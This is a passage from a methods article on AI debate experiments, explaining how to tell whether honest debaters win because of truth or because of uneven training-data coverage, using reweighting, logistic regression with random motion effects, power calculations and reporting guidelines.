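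Liu and colleagues used a similar design to test rhetorical tricks. They applied each trick to either the true or the false side and compared the results with a shared set of unmanipulated debates. In their model, a variable is 1 when the first side uses the trick, −1 when the second side does, and 0 when neither does. Its coefficient measures how much the trick helps the side that uses it. An experimenter can code briefs in the same way, with a separate coefficient for poorly covered sides.

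Their method of producing the debates is less suitable for a test of briefs. They rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick and left the opponent's unchanged, which keeps everything else equal but means the opponent can't answer anything new. Both debaters should write fresh speeches when testing briefs, since an opponent's reply may cancel much of the benefit of a brief.

The test also needs about 160 independent debates in each condition to distinguish a 70% win rate from a 55% one with 80% power, though running every condition on the same motions can reduce this number. Liu and colleagues had enough judges to detect the average effect of their four tricks, but not the effect of any single one. An experimenter with a few hundred debates should test only one kind of brief.

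### Comparisons between model families

If the same side wins with models from different developers, uneven coverage in their training data could still be the cause. Ceron and colleagues found that separately built corpora lean the same way on political issues, so several models may share the same coverage gap.

Models would also agree if they were all right. In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models from three developers. Before any debate, the models chose the true statement about 85% to 93% of the time. This could be because the statements are true, because the models were trained on the same reports, or both.

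Disagreement between models from different developers isn't much easier to interpret than agreement, because the models also differ in skill, later training and willingness to argue certain positions. A better comparison uses two copies of the same open model, one with extra training on arguments for the poorly covered side.

### Reweighting the motions

If coverage does affect the results, the simplest adjustment is to give equal total weight to the motions where the true side has better coverage and the motions where the false side does. In the running example, honest debaters win 75% of debates on the first kind of motion and 45% on the second. Suppose the set has 80 motions of the first kind and 20 of the second, with one debate on each.

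| | Honest win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 69% ± 9 | 60% to 78% |
| Equal weight | 60% ± 12 | 48% to 72% |

The unadjusted result seems to show clearly that honest debaters have an advantage. After the adjustment, the interval includes 50%, so the result is consistent with honesty making no difference.

The margin of error grows because only 20 debates now carry half the weight, and they contribute 84% of the variance in the adjusted figure. Adding 20 more motions of the same kind would bring the margin back to about 9 points, while adding 20 easy ones would barely change it.

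Even these margins are approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual normal approximation is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, including when questions come in related groups. For 9 wins out of 20, an interval designed for small samples runs from about 26% to 66%.

Errors in measuring coverage can also bias the adjusted win rate. Suppose the experimenter puts one motion in ten in the wrong group. The group of 20 hard motions loses two and gains eight easy ones, so its honest win rate rises from 45% to about 54%. The easy group's rate barely changes. Weighting the two groups equally then gives 64% instead of 60%, so almost half the original bias remains.

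Equal weighting also assumes that the gaps in the two groups are about the same size. If the true side's leads are larger than the false side's, the equally weighted win rate can be 60% even when honesty has no effect. An experimenter whose gaps vary in size should therefore include gap size in a regression.

### A regression with several causes

A logistic regression can estimate the effects of several causes together. Let *p* be the probability that the side supporting the motion wins:

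ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ truth + *b*₂ gap + *b*₃ prior + *b*₄ order + *b*₅ skill + *u*

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Truth | 1 if the motion is true, −1 if it is false |
| Gap | The coverage gap, positive if supporters have more material |
| Prior | The judge's log odds that the motion is true, before the debate |
| Order | 1 if the supporter speaks first, −1 if second |
| Skill | The supporter's skill rating minus the opponent's, or 0 in self-play |
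| *u* | The motion effect, which covers anything else that makes this motion easier for one side |

The constant *b*₀ captures any general tendency to favour supporters of the motion, such as a judge's bias towards answering yes. Skill ratings should come from debates on other motions, so that the same wins don't appear on both sides of the equation.

Suppose *b*₁ is 0.45, *b*₂ is 1.3, and everything else is zero. If a motion is true and its supporters have a coverage gap of 0.50, their log odds of winning are 0.45 + 0.65 = 1.10, a 75% chance. With a gap of −0.50, the log odds are −0.20 and the chance is 45%. With a gap of zero, the chance is 61%. To get an adjusted honest win rate from real data, the experimenter sets the gap to zero for every motion, predicts the honest side's chance of winning each one, and averages these chances.

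The motion effect accounts for the similarity between debates on the same motion. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) develops a model of this kind for tests in which several language models answer the same questions. The motion effect should be random, meaning it is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. If the experimenter instead gave each motion its own fixed constant, the effects of truth and coverage could not be separated from those constants, because neither truth nor coverage changes between debates on the same motion. The design also needs several debates per motion, which the swaps of side and order already provide.

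Truth and coverage vary only between motions, so more debates on the same motions add little information about the effect of either. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors, and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. The test therefore needs at least 50 motions, and a model with this many terms will often need more.

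It's worth fitting the model with and without the judge's prior. If the coverage coefficient shrinks a lot when the prior is added, coverage may be acting through the judge, or the prior may have another cause that correlates with coverage. The regression can't separate these explanations, but the test with briefs may help.

For contested motions, the experimenter has to leave truth out of the model, but the model can still estimate how often a side would win with equal coverage and a neutral judge.

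### When truth and coverage nearly coincide

No regression can separate the effect of truth from the effect of coverage if the true side nearly always has more material. The next table uses the same win rates, 75% and 45%, with one debate on each of 100 motions.

| Motions whose false side has better coverage | Margin of error for the adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 9 points |
| 20 | ± 12 points |
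| 5 | ± 22 points |
| 2 | ± 35 points |
| 0 | No estimate without further assumptions |

With only two hard motions, the adjusted win rate depends almost entirely on two debates. Software will still print coefficients for truth and coverage, but a different verdict in one debate could change both substantially. Dropping coverage from the model only hides the problem, because the truth coefficient then includes the effect of coverage.

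If the true side's coverage gap ranges from 0.30 to 0.90, the experimenter can fit a line to the win rates and extend it to a gap of zero, but has no debates near zero to check the result against. The first few arguments may matter far more than the next hundred. The real relationship would then be a curve, and the line would give the wrong answer.

Carro and colleagues used invented false statements in 2026, so reweighting their results can't show how honest debaters would do with equal coverage. With data like these, the options are to add hard motions, run a test with briefs, or report the combined effect of truth and coverage without separating the two.

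### What to report

Readers need enough detail to redo the adjustment. For each motion, the experimenter should publish the correct answer and its source, the counts behind the coverage gap, the judge's prior, and the wins for each side in each speaking order. The experimenter should also report how and when they measured coverage, since a different search might put some motions in another group.

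Miller recommends printing the number of questions and the number of groups of related questions beside every score, with the standard error in parentheses. For a debate experiment, this means giving both the number of debates and the number of motions. When two methods use the same motions, the report should give the difference on each motion, because this usually yields a smaller margin of error than comparing the two averages.

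The unadjusted and adjusted win rates belong side by side, with the results for each group of motions. In the example, a reader who sees 75% from 80 motions and 45% from 20 can tell where the 69% comes from and how little evidence there is on the hard motions.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that scores can change when only the judge does, so the judge needs its own documentation. The paper recommends reporting results for separate parts of the dataset, tests for known biases, the correlation between judges' errors, and a log of how the software handled each verdict. The log matters because software that can't read a verdict may record a default answer. If that default is always the first debater, a formatting fault will look like a side advantage. Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a vote adds little when its errors are correlated.

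The experimenter should choose the coverage measure, the groups and the adjustment before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise it's easy to keep trying definitions of coverage until the honest win rate looks right. Liu and colleagues registered their plan in advance and listed every departure from it, including a change in how they expressed the main effect. They also released all 68 debates, so other researchers can check the verdicts against the arguments the judges read.
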